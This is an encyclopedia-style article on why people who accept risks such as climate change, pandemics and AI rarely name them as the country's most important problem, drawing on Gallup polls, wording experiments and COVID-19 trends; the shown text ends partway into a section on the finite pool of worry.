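# Belief in a risk without prioritizing it in public opinion

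## How surveys measure belief, worry and priority

Pollsters have found for decades that people can believe in a danger without wanting it dealt with first. Large majorities of Americans say that climate change, pandemics and advanced AI are serious dangers, but hardly any name one of the three when asked what the country's most important problem is. In September 2026, 1% of respondents named the environment, 1% named computer technology, and less than half a percent named disease, according to *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running table of answers.

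Some of this gap comes from how pollsters ask questions and count answers, and some from what people want. Separating the two requires distinguishing five things that everyday talk about "concern" tends to blur. *Acceptance* means saying, in reply to a direct question, that a risk is real and serious. *Worry* is the emotional response, which pollsters usually gauge by asking people how worried they are. *Attention* is how much people or news media think, read or talk about an issue in a given period. *Priority* is how a person ranks the issue against others. *Political demand* is pressure, through votes, donations, contact with officials or protest, that politicians can observe and expect to suffer for ignoring.

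In the usual account, a person accepts that a risk is real, starts to worry, pays attention, gives the issue higher priority, and then votes or writes to a representative because of it, which may change policy. People can stop at any step. Someone may agree that another pandemic is likely without dreading it, and someone who lies awake over AI may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. The order can also vary, since a burst of news coverage can raise attention before anybody worries. Policy can change without majority pressure, because a small *issue public*, the minority of citizens who care enough about one issue to let it guide their vote or activism, can create demand that a mildly concerned majority never does.

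Political scientists often use the word "salience" for several of these quantities, which has caused much confusion. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* separates two of its meanings: the attention an issue gets from important actors in the political system, and the importance a person attaches to it. The first meaning falls under attention and the second under priority.

### The most-important-problem question

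George Gallup developed the standard measure of the public's priorities in the 1930s. The current wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, without hearing a list of options, and coders sort the answers into categories. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) counts more than 450 surveys between 1950 and about 2010 in which pollsters asked Americans this question or a variant of it.

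In the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 randomly selected adults and sorted their answers into nearly fifty categories, from "high cost of living/inflation" to "lack of respect for each other". The margin of error was four percentage points. One percent of that sample is about 12 people, so a rare answer's move from "less than half a percent" to 1% between months means little.

The percentages in each column of the table add up to more than 100% because Gallup counts every problem a respondent mentions, and some people mention two or three. The total was 137% in June 2026 and at least 133% in every month from January to September. Each subtotal counts a respondent only once. In June the separate economic categories added up to 43%, but only 36% of respondents named at least one economic problem. 73% named at least one non-economic problem and 2% had no opinion. These three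 groups add up to 111%, so roughly one person in nine must have named both kinds of problem. On average people gave a little under 1.4 answers, so the question falls between a strict single choice and a short list, though much closer to the single choice.

How pollsters group answers matters as much as how they count them. For most of 2026, the largest category was "the government/poor leadership", at 30% in September, which combines complaints that have little in common. FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* (2026) reported from Gallup's data that 44% of Democrats, 24% of independents and 19% of Republicans gave an answer of this type in February. Most of those Democrats meant Donald Trump or things they associated with his administration, while the Republicans more often meant the Democrats, corruption or gridlock. Two people who each see the other's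 party as the country's main problem are therefore counted together. This category has also helped make the US an outlier internationally. Gallup asked a version of the question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries in 2025, and Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) counted only eight other countries where politics came first.

Surveys can scatter answers about a new risk across several categories. Gallup's list has no category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", and Gallup could plausibly count the answer that AI is taking people's jobs either there or under unemployment.

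### Ratings, lists and rankings

Other formats remove or reduce the competition between issues. In an *importance rating*, the pollster reads out issues one at a time and asks how important each is, and people can rate as many as they like highly. In September 2024, 52% of registered voters told Gallup (2024) that the economy was extremely important to their vote and another 38% said it was very important, for a total of 90%. That same month, 44% of adults named any economic problem in reply to the open question. Half of voters rated even climate change, which ranked second from last, as extremely or very important.

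The Pew Research Center uses two similar formats. One asks whether an issue is "very important" to a person's vote. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported in October that clear majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters said this about the future of democracy. A month earlier, 3% had named elections or democracy in response to Gallup's open question. Pew's other format asks whether something is a "very big problem" for the country. Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*, found that people across the political spectrum say this about money in politics and the parties' inability to work together.

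Worry questions follow the same pattern, and healthcare gives the cleanest comparison because Gallup used both formats in March 2026. When asked about 16 domestic issues in turn, 61% of Americans said they worried "a great deal" about healthcare, more than about any other issue (Gallup, *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*, 2026). In that month's open question, 3% named it. Healthcare was near the top again in the autumn importance ratings. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reported just before the midterm elections that half of registered voters called it extremely important, the same share as for the economy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leaders in Gallup's own ratings.

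Ratings have flaws too, as the open question does. When people can rate everything high, most issues bunch together. At least a slight majority worried "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about each of the 16 issues on Gallup's March list. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argues that asking people whether issues are "very", "somewhat", "slightly" or not at all important gives almost no basis for telling the issues apart. Ratings also move with party loyalty. The average share of Republicans who worried a great deal across Gallup's issues fell from 53% in Joe Biden's last year as president to 30% in March 2026, while the Democrats' average rose from 37% to 51%. Changes in the country's problems are unlikely to explain these opposite shifts.

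Voters may also misjudge which issues influence their choices. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) used items from the 1979 and 1980 American election surveys that asked people how important various issues were to them. The data did not show respondents giving more weight to the issues they called important when judging candidates, although in theory they should. A high importance rating is therefore weak evidence of political demand, even when the question mentions the vote.

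List questions fall between these extremes. In a "top three" question, each person picks three issues, so the percentages add up to nearly 300%. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict what voters would care about, and 93% picked inflation, 74% the economy and 37% health care, with all the answers adding up to 294%. Comparing those figures directly with Gallup's would lead a reader to badly overestimate how much agreement there is. Rowland's *Poll* (2026) reported that 46% of voters put inflation in their top three in October 2026, while 13% chose the national debt and government spending. Gallup's nearest open-ended categories stood at 13% and 2% in September.

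Taking only one answer doesn't make polls comparable either. FiftyPlusOne's *Affordability concerns are even more important to voters than in 2024* (2026) reports that 36% of Americans chose inflation as the most important issue at one point in 2026 in YouGov's surveys for *The Economist*, up from 24% in October 2024. In the first nine months of 2026, no more than 16% named the cost of living in response to Gallup's open question. YouGov shows people a list, which reminds them of issues they might not otherwise mention. In Rasmussen Reports' *54% Say Economy Will Be Most Important Midterm Issue*, 54% of voters said in September that the economy would be the most important issue in the midterms, while 31% of Gallup's respondents named any economic problem.

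The strictest format is a *forced ranking*, in which people put all the issues in order without ties. It yields the most information, but pollsters seldom use it because few respondents will sort 16 items over the telephone.

### One hundred people and a second-ranked risk

Question format alone can greatly change survey results. Suppose 100 people all consider a risk serious and rank it second among the country's problems. All of them would call it serious if asked about it directly, but none would name it if asked for the country's single most important problem.

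| Format | What each person does | Score of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance question | Says whether the risk is serious | 100% |
| Top-three list | Picks three issues | 100% |
| Open question, all answers counted | Names one problem, sometimes two | Up to about a third |
| Question that takes one answer | Names or picks one problem | 0% |
| Forced ranking | Orders every issue | Second place from everybody |

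Nobody in this example is confused or insincere. The 100% and the 0% describe the same opinions.

A question that allows only one answer can also give a risk 0% in two very different political situations. Suppose 100 people all rank the risk second, and their first choices are split evenly among 20 other problems. The risk would beat any one of those problems 95 to 5, because only the five people who ranked that problem first prefer it to the risk. A politician who took up the risk would please nearly everyone more than one who took up any other problem. If all 100 people instead ranked the economy first, the risk would lose to it 100 to 0, and a politician who neglected the economy for the risk would be unpopular. To tell which situation holds, researchers would have to look at the percentages for the other problems or ask for second choices.

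### Important issues and problems

The objection that political scientists have pressed hardest concerns the word "problem". Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that researchers had been confusing the importance of an issue with the degree to which it is going badly. (The journal *Electoral Studies* published the final version in 2005, with a subtitle that gives the argument away: "The problem with 'most important problem'".)

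The argument starts from a standard model of voting in which people prefer politicians whose positions are close to their own. For each issue, call what a person wants S and what the person is getting Q. The distance between them, |S − Q|, is the size of the problem. Each issue also has a weight, b, for how much it matters to that person, and a person's weights add up to 1. How important a *problem* the issue is depends on both:

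important problem = b × |S − Q|

The most important problem is the issue with the largest product of weight and distance. (Wlezien also lets the distance be squared, which changes nothing essential.) If someone gives healthcare a weight of 0.5 and healthcare is close to how they want it, at a distance of 0.1, the product is 0.05. If they give fuel prices a weight of only 0.1 but prices are far from what they want, at a distance of 0.9, the product is 0.09. This person would name fuel prices as the most important problem, although healthcare matters five times as much to them.

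The model also implies that an issue's share of answers can change when nothing about that issue has changed, because each person names only the issue they consider most important. This matters for risks that stay at 1%. If a war ends, people who would have named the war must name something else. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives the example of an unusually hot summer or a flood, which can put crime out of voters' minds even if nothing has been done about crime.

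Wlezien tested this on Gallup responses from 1973 to 2000, using two yearly indicators as proxies for how badly things were going. The proxy for the economy was an index of leading economic indicators, and the proxy for national security was the balance of Americans who disliked Russia. Together they accounted for just over 73% of the year-to-year variation in economic answers and a little under 60% of the variation in foreign-affairs answers. They also accounted for about 68% of the variation in all other answers, even though neither indicator has anything to do with crime, schools or the environment. For each one-unit worsening in the economic index, economic mentions rose by 1.37 percentage points, while foreign mentions fell by 0.51 and all other mentions by 0.96, so the losses roughly matched the gain.

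Changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, between a quarter and two fifths of the total, which also includes sampling error. Wlezien then tested whether the public responded more to changes in military spending, or policymakers responded more to the public, when more people mentioned defense, as would be expected if mentions measured importance. The raw mentions showed neither effect. With the effect of the two indicators removed, mentions came close to showing an effect on policymakers but didn't reach conventional significance.

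The exact percentages deserve some caution because they rest on 28 yearly observations and two rough indicators, one of which Wlezien had to hold at its 1994 value for the last six years. The results also concern change over time, so they explain why mentions of the economy jump in a recession but not why an issue stays at the bottom for 20 years. It could stay there because people consider it unimportant, because other problems keep seeming more pressing, or because many people feel that nothing has gone wrong yet. The last explanation seems especially relevant to future risks, because Wlezien suspects that people judge problems more by outcomes than by policy, and a future catastrophe has not yet produced any outcomes.

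Some pollsters ask for the most important *issue* rather than the most important *problem*, but Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two questions produce strikingly similar answers. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Respondents may not be describing their own priorities. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns 2010) distinguished people who name what matters to them from people who name whatever seems to top the national agenda. It found signs of the latter in the 2005 British election study, where respondents often named issues prominent in the campaign as "most important". The answers are also a poor guide to what people want government to spend money on, according to *Preferences, Problems and Representation* (Jennings and Wlezien 2015).

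### Country or world, today or the future

Two other words in the question, "country" and "today", make people less likely to name a risk that is global and lies mostly in the future. Yeager and colleagues tested how much difference these words make in three experiments in the autumn of 2009. In the first, 906 members of a national internet panel each got one of four wordings at random. Interviewers had recruited the panel by visiting randomly selected homes. The researchers coded only the first problem each person mentioned, so the percentages in each of these columns cannot add up to more than 100%.

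| Most important problem facing... | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| the country today | 49% | 1% |
| the world today | 32% | 7% |
| the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| the world in the future if nothing is done to stop it ("most serious" problem) | 10% | 25% |

With the last wording, global warming and the environment came first. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November, sponsored by the Associated Press and Stanford University, compared only the first and last wordings and had a similar result. The share of respondents naming the environment rose from 2% with the first wording to 21% with the last, while the share naming the economy fell from 54% to 16%.

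The third experiment tested parts of the wording separately, using 12 versions of the question. Its 3,486 respondents came from an opt-in internet panel, which is a weaker sample, though the results matched those of the other two experiments. Changing "country" to "world" increased mentions of the environment by 10 percentage points. Changing "today" to "the future" added 6 points, and including "if nothing is done to stop it" added 2. Whether the question said "important" or "serious" made no difference.

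The study by Yeager and colleagues is the best direct evidence that wording creates part of the gap, and it is strong. People who would have said "the economy" to Gallup said "global warming" when asked about the world's future. What this means for priority is less clear. Naming the most serious problem the world will face if nobody acts is a conditional forecast, which is closer to accepting a risk than to wanting the government to deal with it before unemployment. Yeager and colleagues respond that 76% of people in their telephone survey wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into such future problems, and that 24% of this group named the environment, compared with 11% of the rest. But the effort question named no particular problem and no cost, so, as with every other rating, people could say yes without giving up anything else. The researchers didn't regard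 the traditional question as flawed and recommended asking both.

The new wording also did not increase mentions of every distant danger. In the first experiment, terrorism rose from 2% in the first version to 10% in the last, and overpopulation rose from 0% to 5%. Disease reached only 1%, even though the experiment took place in September 2009, during the swine flu pandemic.

### How finely the answers are sorted

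Pollsters can make an issue look large or tiny by grouping answers differently, even when the question stays the same. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis asked Americans for "the single most important problem facing the country" in six survey waves between October 2023 and May 2025. In *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, Shin (2025) analyzed the answers of 10,492 people. Half of the answers were two words or shorter. Shin counted words and two-word phrases instead of assigning answers to broad headings, and merged only near-synonyms such as "global warming" and "climate change".

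When answers are sorted into such narrow categories, no issue gets a large share. "Inflation" came first in every wave, with between 6.1% and 7.5% of respondents. "Economy" drew 3.8% to 5.7%, and "cost of living" had its own entry. "Immigration" and "illegal immigration" were also listed separately. "Climate change" got 1.2% to 1.9%, which was enough to keep it in the top ten throughout. In the same six months, Gallup's combined economic category ranged from 30% to 43%.

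Both sets of figures show a public that worries about money, but they differ in how many similar answers they count as one. In Shin's count, the leading answer outnumbers climate change by between three and six to one. In Gallup's table for September 2026, all economic problems together outnumber the environment by 31 to 1. Neither ratio is the true one, because each depends on how answers are grouped. Broad categories are reasonable when the answers in them call for similar action, as "inflation" and "cost of living" presumably do, but less reasonable for "the government".

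### Which parts of the gap are real

The size of the gap between belief and priority is largely an artefact of how the questions are asked. Acceptance questions and ratings raise the figures for belief and worry, because respondents can agree that something is serious without giving anything up. The priority figure is lower because the question leaves room for only one answer, asks about the country and uses the word "problem". Subtracting 1% from a large majority therefore doesn't produce a useful number, and "only 1% care about the environment" is a false reading of Gallup's table.

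It is still very unlikely that a risk scoring 1% is nearly everyone's second choice, as in the invented example, and loses out only because the question has room for one answer. Gallup records more than four answers for every three respondents. A problem that most people ranked second should appear in many of the extra answers, yet the environment stays at about 1% when they are included. Yeager and colleagues likewise found nearly identical results whether they counted first mentions or all of them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who volunteer a second problem may differ from those who stop at one, and a quick answer on the telephone isn't a considered ranking.

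The order of issues also partly holds when respondents don't have to choose between them. Climate change came at or near the bottom of Gallup's importance ratings in both 2018 and 2024, though voters could have called it extremely important without rating anything else lower. The national debt ranks low in both the top-three list and the open question. Healthcare doesn't fit this pattern, since it ranks first among worries but only 3% named it in the open question. Shin cites the political scientist John Zaller's account, in which people answer surveys with whatever is at the top of their heads when asked. A chronic problem like the cost of medical care may be there less often than this month's news, so the open question probably understates the priority of such issues.

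In the third experiment by Yeager and colleagues, four of the 12 wordings asked about the future of the United States. With those, the environment never got above 8% and the economy never fell below 27%. The environment overtook the economy only when the question asked about the future and did not limit people to the United States. Elections are national and the winners take office within months, so the traditional question about the country today comes closest to the choice voters face.

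## Climate change and pandemics: what people accept and what they name

Climate change is the easiest risk to follow from acceptance to priority, because pollsters ask Americans about every step. Gallup, the Pew Research Center and a joint team from Yale and George Mason universities all did so between early March and late April 2026. Pandemics provide a different kind of evidence, because Gallup recorded COVID-19 going from absent to the top of its list of problems in about two months, and then falling.

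### What Americans accept about climate change

Sixty-eight percent of Americans think global warming is happening and 16% think it isn't, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), an April survey of 1,068 adults by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. The share who think it is happening rises to 78% when undecided people's best guesses are included.

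The three pollsters report different shares of people who blame human activity for climate change, and most of the difference probably comes from the answers they offered. The share was 64% in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 59% in the survey by Yale and George Mason, and 48% in Pew's survey of 3,524 adults, reported in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). Nearly all of Gallup's respondents chose either human pollution or natural changes, whereas 12% of Pew's said there was no solid evidence of warming and 17% weren't sure. Among people who picked one of the two causes, 66% chose human activity in Gallup's poll and 69% did in each of the other two.

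Fewer people expect global warming to harm them than expect it to harm others. Yale and George Mason found that 68% expected it to do at least moderate harm to future generations, 58% to people in the United States, and 45% to themselves. Gallup found a similar drop, from 61% who believe the effects have already begun to 45% who expect a threat to themselves or their way of life in their lifetime. So part of the apparent acceptance is concern for other people, many of them not yet born. People may sincerely feel that concern and still not think of it when a pollster asks them to name the country's problems.

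Two thirds of Americans also worry about climate change. Yale and George Mason found 66% at least somewhat worried, and Gallup found 66% worried a great deal or a fair amount. The polls differ more on the strongest answer, with 44% telling Gallup they worried "a great deal" and 29% telling Yale and George Mason they were "very worried". Climate change ranked below other environmental worries in the same Gallup survey, in which 50% worried a great deal about polluted lakes, rivers and reservoirs, and 46% about the environmental impact of AI data centers (UPI, 2026).

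These numbers have hardly changed in ten years. Gallup's "great deal" share has stayed between 39% and 46% since 2017, after falling as low as 25% in 2011. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) shows that 40% of adults called climate change a very big problem for the country in November 2016 and 39% did in April 2026. In between, the share ranged from 36% to a high of 48% in September 2019.

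### What they name instead

In March 2026, 44% of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change. That same month, less than half a percent named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's most important problem (Gallup, 2026). The share was 1% in every month from April to September. In September, about 30% named economic problems and about 30% named the government. Donald Trump's return to the White House doesn't explain the low figure, since the environment never got above 2% in the table Gallup (2025) published in spring 2025, which goes back to Joe Biden's last months in office.

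Climate change does little better in polls that read out a list of issues, so forgetfulness doesn't explain much of this. Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) found that 2% of likely midterm voters considered climate change the most important issue for their vote, compared with 48% for the economy and 17% for immigration. The poll, conducted in late February, asked 1,061 voters to choose from eight issues, including climate change (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026).

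A poll of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2025) is more telling because the same people answered both kinds of question, one after the other. Forty-two percent said climate change was very important to how they would vote for Congress, and 29% said it was somewhat important. When the voters then had to choose the single most important issue, 24% chose the economy, 16% chose inflation and no more than 5% chose climate change.

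Slightly more people name climate change when they can choose three priorities. The Environmental Voter Project, a group that works to get environmentalists to vote, commissioned a survey of 5,014 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races. Its *Midterm Battleground State Poll* (2026) reported that 23% of Democrats and 19% of independents put "climate change and pollution" among their top three priorities for elected leaders. The issue ranked fifth of 11 for Democrats and sixth for independents. The group's concession that climate change is "still not a top-tier voter priority" deserves some weight, because the group would presumably have liked a higher figure and adding pollution to the label could only have raised it.

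Even among Democrats, only about a quarter name climate change on that list, so most people who consider it serious put at least three other issues ahead of it.

The trend on such lists is harder to interpret. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, where respondents chose their top three, climate change fell from 26.4% in 2024 to 14.5% in 2026. But over the same period "political conflict" fell from 27.2% to exactly zero and national security dropped by half, which suggests that the organization changed its list of options. That change may explain some or all of the fall for climate change.

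Climate change also falls well behind when people rate each issue separately. In the autumn of 2025, 35% of registered voters called global warming very important to their vote, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions*, which reported another round of the Yale and George Mason survey. A year later Hartig found that 84% said the same of the economy. Global warming already ranked low before the 2022 midterms, when Sternberg (2022), in *'Policy problem from hell' takes a back seat in midterm elections*, cited a Yale report in which registered voters placed it 24th of 29 issues.

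### How much party explains

The national averages don't show how far apart the two parties are. In Gallup's March survey, they disagree about nearly everything to do with climate change.

| View of global warming, March 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its effects have already begun | 82% | 66% | 28% |
| Pollution from human activities is the main cause of rising temperatures | 90% | 65% | 28% |
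| It will threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime | 68% | 47% | 12% |

In 2001, majorities of all three groups blamed human activities, including 52% of Republicans. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal has since fallen to 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Republicans are less opposed to action than these beliefs suggest, since Kennedy and Pula found that 54% want the US to take part in international efforts on climate change. Among Republicans under 30, 48% say the federal government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

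Views about priority divide along the same lines. In their April survey, Yale and George Mason found that 49% of registered voters wanted global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress. The figure was 84% among liberal Democrats, 70% among moderate and conservative Democrats, 36% among liberal and moderate Republicans, and 11% among conservative Republicans.

In April, 63% of Democrats and people who lean toward them told Pew that climate change was a very big problem, but in September at least 97% of the group named something else. The group makes up roughly half of all adults, so even if it included everyone who named the environment, only about 2% of its members did so, or 3% if rounding hid a few more. Disbelief in the danger among half the country therefore doesn't explain why climate change scores only 1%.

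Comparing climate change with other issues supports the same conclusion. The table below compares Pew's ratings from April 2026 with the answers to Gallup's open question in the same month. Gallup's categories are a little broader than Pew's items.

| Issue | Very big problem: all adults | Republicans | Democrats | Named as most important problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 39% | 14% | 63% | 1% |
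| Illegal immigration | 38% | 60% | 17% | 11% |
| International terrorism | 38% | 46% | 29% | Under 0.5% |
| Violent crime | 47% | 55% | 38% | 2% |
| Affordability of healthcare | 73% | 60% | 85% | 3% |

Illegal immigration and climate change are each called a very big problem by the same share of adults, but most of those who say so about immigration are Republicans, while most who say so about climate change are Democrats. Yet people were about 11 times as likely to name immigration in the open question. The comparison isn't exact, because Gallup also counts people who are angry about deportations, many of whom are presumably Democrats. Still, an issue can divide the parties this sharply and be named by a tenth of the country.

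Terrorism resembles climate change much more closely. Nearly four in ten adults consider it a very big problem, but almost nobody names it. In most months an attack is only a possibility, so terrorism is more like a future catastrophe than a border dispute in the news. Healthcare again has no simple explanation.

Some Democrats may have climate policy in mind when they name the government. Kennedy and Pula note that the Trump administration has withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power-plant emissions, and 87% of Democrats say the government does too little about climate change. Someone furious about this could reasonably tell Gallup "Trump". How many do is unknown, but many Democrats complained about the government for many other reasons, so climate policy is unlikely to account for much of the total.

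### Other countries, and the European exception

Acceptance is higher in much of the world than in the US. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024), the largest study, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. It found that 89% wanted their national government to do more against global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to help. People who say they would pay may not do so, but this question includes a cost, which few acceptance questions do.

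For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked people in 107 countries between March and October 2025 to name their own country's most important problem. The median share naming the environment and climate change was 3%, the same as for health. The medians were higher for the economy (23%), work (10%), politics and government (8%), and safety and security (7%). A median of 3% still allows for much higher shares in a few countries.

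The economy came first or tied for first in 71 of the 107 countries. Poverty is part of the reason. Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem* reported that a median of 38% in low-income countries named the economy or the cost of food and shelter, compared with 21% in high-income countries. Once their basic needs are secure, people in rich countries seem to turn to politics rather than long-term dangers, which suggests that poverty isn't the whole reason. A median of 14% named politics in high-income countries, compared with 5% in the poorest.

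The few dangers that dominate the answers in Gallup's study are ones people are living through. In Ukraine, 83% named safety or security, as did 71% in Israel. Less than 10% in either country mentioned any other national problem.

The environment may score low because many people think their country is handling it well. Gallup's *World More Satisfied With Efforts to Preserve Environment* (2026) found that a median of 57% of adults across 140 countries were satisfied with efforts to preserve the environment in 2025, the most favorable result in 20 years of polling. In Wlezien's terms, the environment can matter to these people without being a problem. This satisfaction is hard to reconcile with the 89% who wanted more done about global warming. People may think of parks and clean rivers when they hear "the environment", or they may be satisfied with current efforts and still welcome more.

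Climate change ranks higher when people are asked about the world instead of their country. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge* (2026) reports that people in its international survey considered those three the most urgent *global* threats. This fits the wording experiments by Yeager and colleagues.

The clearest exceptions to climate change's usual low ranking among public concerns come from Europe. In the autumn of 2019, after a year of school climate strikes, the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey asked people to pick the two most important issues facing the European Union. Climate change came second with 24%, behind immigration with 34%. The format made people more likely to choose climate change, since they picked from a list, could name two issues and were asked about the EU as a whole.

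The British case is harder to dismiss. The polling company Ipsos asks Britons an open question about the issues facing their country and counts every issue they mention. In November 2021, while Britain was hosting the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, 40% mentioned pollution, the environment or climate change. This was the highest share Ipsos had recorded, and more than for any other issue that month. Counting every mention raises the figure, but Gallup also does this and gets 1%. Climate change can therefore come first when people are asked an open question about national problems.

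Climate change didn't stay at the top. As energy and food prices rose across Europe in 2022, inflation and the cost of living ranked first in both the British and the European surveys. By 2025, 21% of British adults named immigration in Gallup's worldwide study, a higher share than anywhere else Gallup lists. The timing suggests that the summit and the news coverage around it lifted climate change to the top in Britain, although their effect can't be separated from that of years of rising concern on the basis of one peak.

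### The rise and fall of COVID-19

Before 2020, Americans seldom considered infectious disease the country's most pressing health problem, let alone its most pressing problem of any kind. Gallup asks separately about the country's most urgent health problem, and the cost of healthcare or access to it led the answers in most years after 2000, The Hill reported in December 2020. The exception was 2001, when someone was mailing anthrax to politicians and journalists and bioterrorism came first. According to BenefitsPRO (2021), AIDS was the only illness to lead the list before COVID-19, and 62% named it in 1987.

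The coronavirus then rose through Gallup's question about the country's most important problem faster than climate change has ever moved in any poll.

| Gallup survey | Named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 13% |
| April 2020 | 45% |
| Early June 2020 | 20% |
| July 2020 | 30% |
| August 2020 | 35% |
| February 2021 | 26% |
| April 2021 | 20% |
| June 2021 | 8% |
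| July 2021 | 12% |
| September 2026 (all diseases) | Under 0.5% |

UPI (2020) reported that mentions of the virus more than tripled between March and April 2020, while mentions of the government fell from 27% to 20%. Mentions of the virus then began to fall almost immediately, and by early June their share had dropped by more than half, though the epidemic was far from over. Nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd were under way at the time, and nearly twice as many Americans named race relations in June as in August, judging by the changes given in UPI's August report (UPI, 2020). When the protests subsided, mentions of the virus rose again, recovering most of the earlier drop.

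The share who named the virus didn't track deaths. In early December 2020 the US recorded 3,157 deaths in one day, about 20% more than on the worst day of the spring. Deaths stayed high through much of that winter, but by February 2021 only 26% named the virus, compared with 45% in the first weeks of the pandemic. Familiarity may partly explain the drop, and so may the vaccines, which gave people reason to expect the pandemic to end.

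By June 2021, a little over a year after the peak, the share of Americans naming COVID-19 as the most important problem was 8%. COVID-19 was out of the top two for the first time since the pandemic began, according to *Fewer Americans Cite COVID-19 As Most Important Problem* (2021). Government, race relations, immigration and the economy all ranked higher in Gallup figures reported by the Miami Herald. Gallup attributed the decline to more people being vaccinated and most restrictions ending. Gallup's *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem* (2021) recorded a rise to 12% in July, an increase small enough that it could be partly sampling error.

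In November 2021, 45% of respondents still called COVID-19 the country's most urgent health problem, down from 67% a year earlier, according to Gallup (2021). The question covered only health problems, so few other serious problems competed with it. In responses to Research!America's top-three question, the share naming COVID-19 among the most serious issues also fell, from 52.1% in 2022 to 20.4% in 2023, between 5% and 8% in 2024, and 3.0% in 2026.

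None of these questions is about the next pandemic. People who stop naming COVID-19 may think another pandemic is unlikely, or they may think one is quite likely but not happening now. The limited evidence on acceptance favors the second reading. In a Pew survey of 19 countries in the spring of 2022, when COVID-19 was already slipping down Americans' lists of priorities, a median of about six in ten people called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to their country. In April 2026, 79% of Americans told Yale and George Mason that they worried about diseases carried by mosquitoes and ticks harming their local area, while 66% worried about global warming. Lyme disease isn't a pandemic, and people can say they are worried without giving anything up, but these answers suggest that most people still see infectious disease as a threat.

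### A standing risk and an emergency

Climate change and pandemics were each the top problem for 1% of Americans or fewer in the autumn of 2026. Concern about climate change has been high and nearly flat for a decade, but Americans have almost never put it first. They put COVID-19 first for a few months because it was happening, but they have not given the possibility of another pandemic any of that priority.

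Within weeks, the pandemic became the most common answer to an open question about the country, even though it was a global danger that scientists had to explain and most people couldn't see for themselves. This shows that Americans can rank such a danger above their finances. Climate change's low rank therefore can't be explained by an inability to do so.

Believing that the harm has arrived isn't enough to make people name a risk, however. Almost half of Americans (47%) think global warming is hurting people in the US "right now", and 46% say they have experienced its effects themselves, but only 1% name it. The pandemic changed daily life more abruptly and completely. It closed schools and workplaces across the country in a single month, so people worried about a lost job or a sick parent had good reason to name the virus as the cause. Warming does its damage unevenly and over decades,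 and it mostly makes existing problems worse.

People may then name a problem without naming its cause. In a survey by Yale and George Mason, 67% of registered voters said global warming affects the cost of living in the United States, and 61% said it raises what they pay for groceries. A voter who believes this and is struggling with food bills will most likely answer "inflation" when Gallup asks, and Gallup will record an economic problem. Similarly, if a future pandemic began as a shortage of hospital beds, people could name the shortage and not the pandemic. Gallup doesn't ask people why they chose their answer, so the number of economic answers that reflect worry about climate is unknown. Even if it is large, a politician reading the results would see demand for lower prices rather than for climate policy.

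## The finite pool of worry: does one threat displace another?

When COVID-19 rose to the top of Gallup's list in the spring of 2020, other problems fell. Climate change also fell in Europe two years later, when energy and food prices rose. Psychologists often explain such shifts with the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity to worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. If this is right, climate change may rank low because people are already worrying about rent and groceries, and a campaign that frightened people about one danger would make them worry less about the rest. A more modest hypothesis, the *finite pool of attention*, is that attention to one threat displaces attention to others, whether or not people worry less about them.

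Researchers have tested these ideas against recessions, a pandemic and a war. The evidence for limited attention is much stronger than the evidence for limited worry.

### From bad days to fourteen farmers

Later authors cite Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer's *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events* (1991) as the origin of the idea, though it studied the timing of emotional events rather than risk. Linville and Fischer asked people whether they would rather have emotionally charged events happen on the same day or on different days. People generally preferred different days, which Linville and Fischer explained with a "renewable resources" model, in which coping with an event uses up emotional resources that then recover.

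They did not measure whether worry about one risk lowers worry about another. Because the resources in their model recover, the limit applies to what a person can cope with in a short time. This gives little support to the claim that a recession can hold down worry about the climate for two years.

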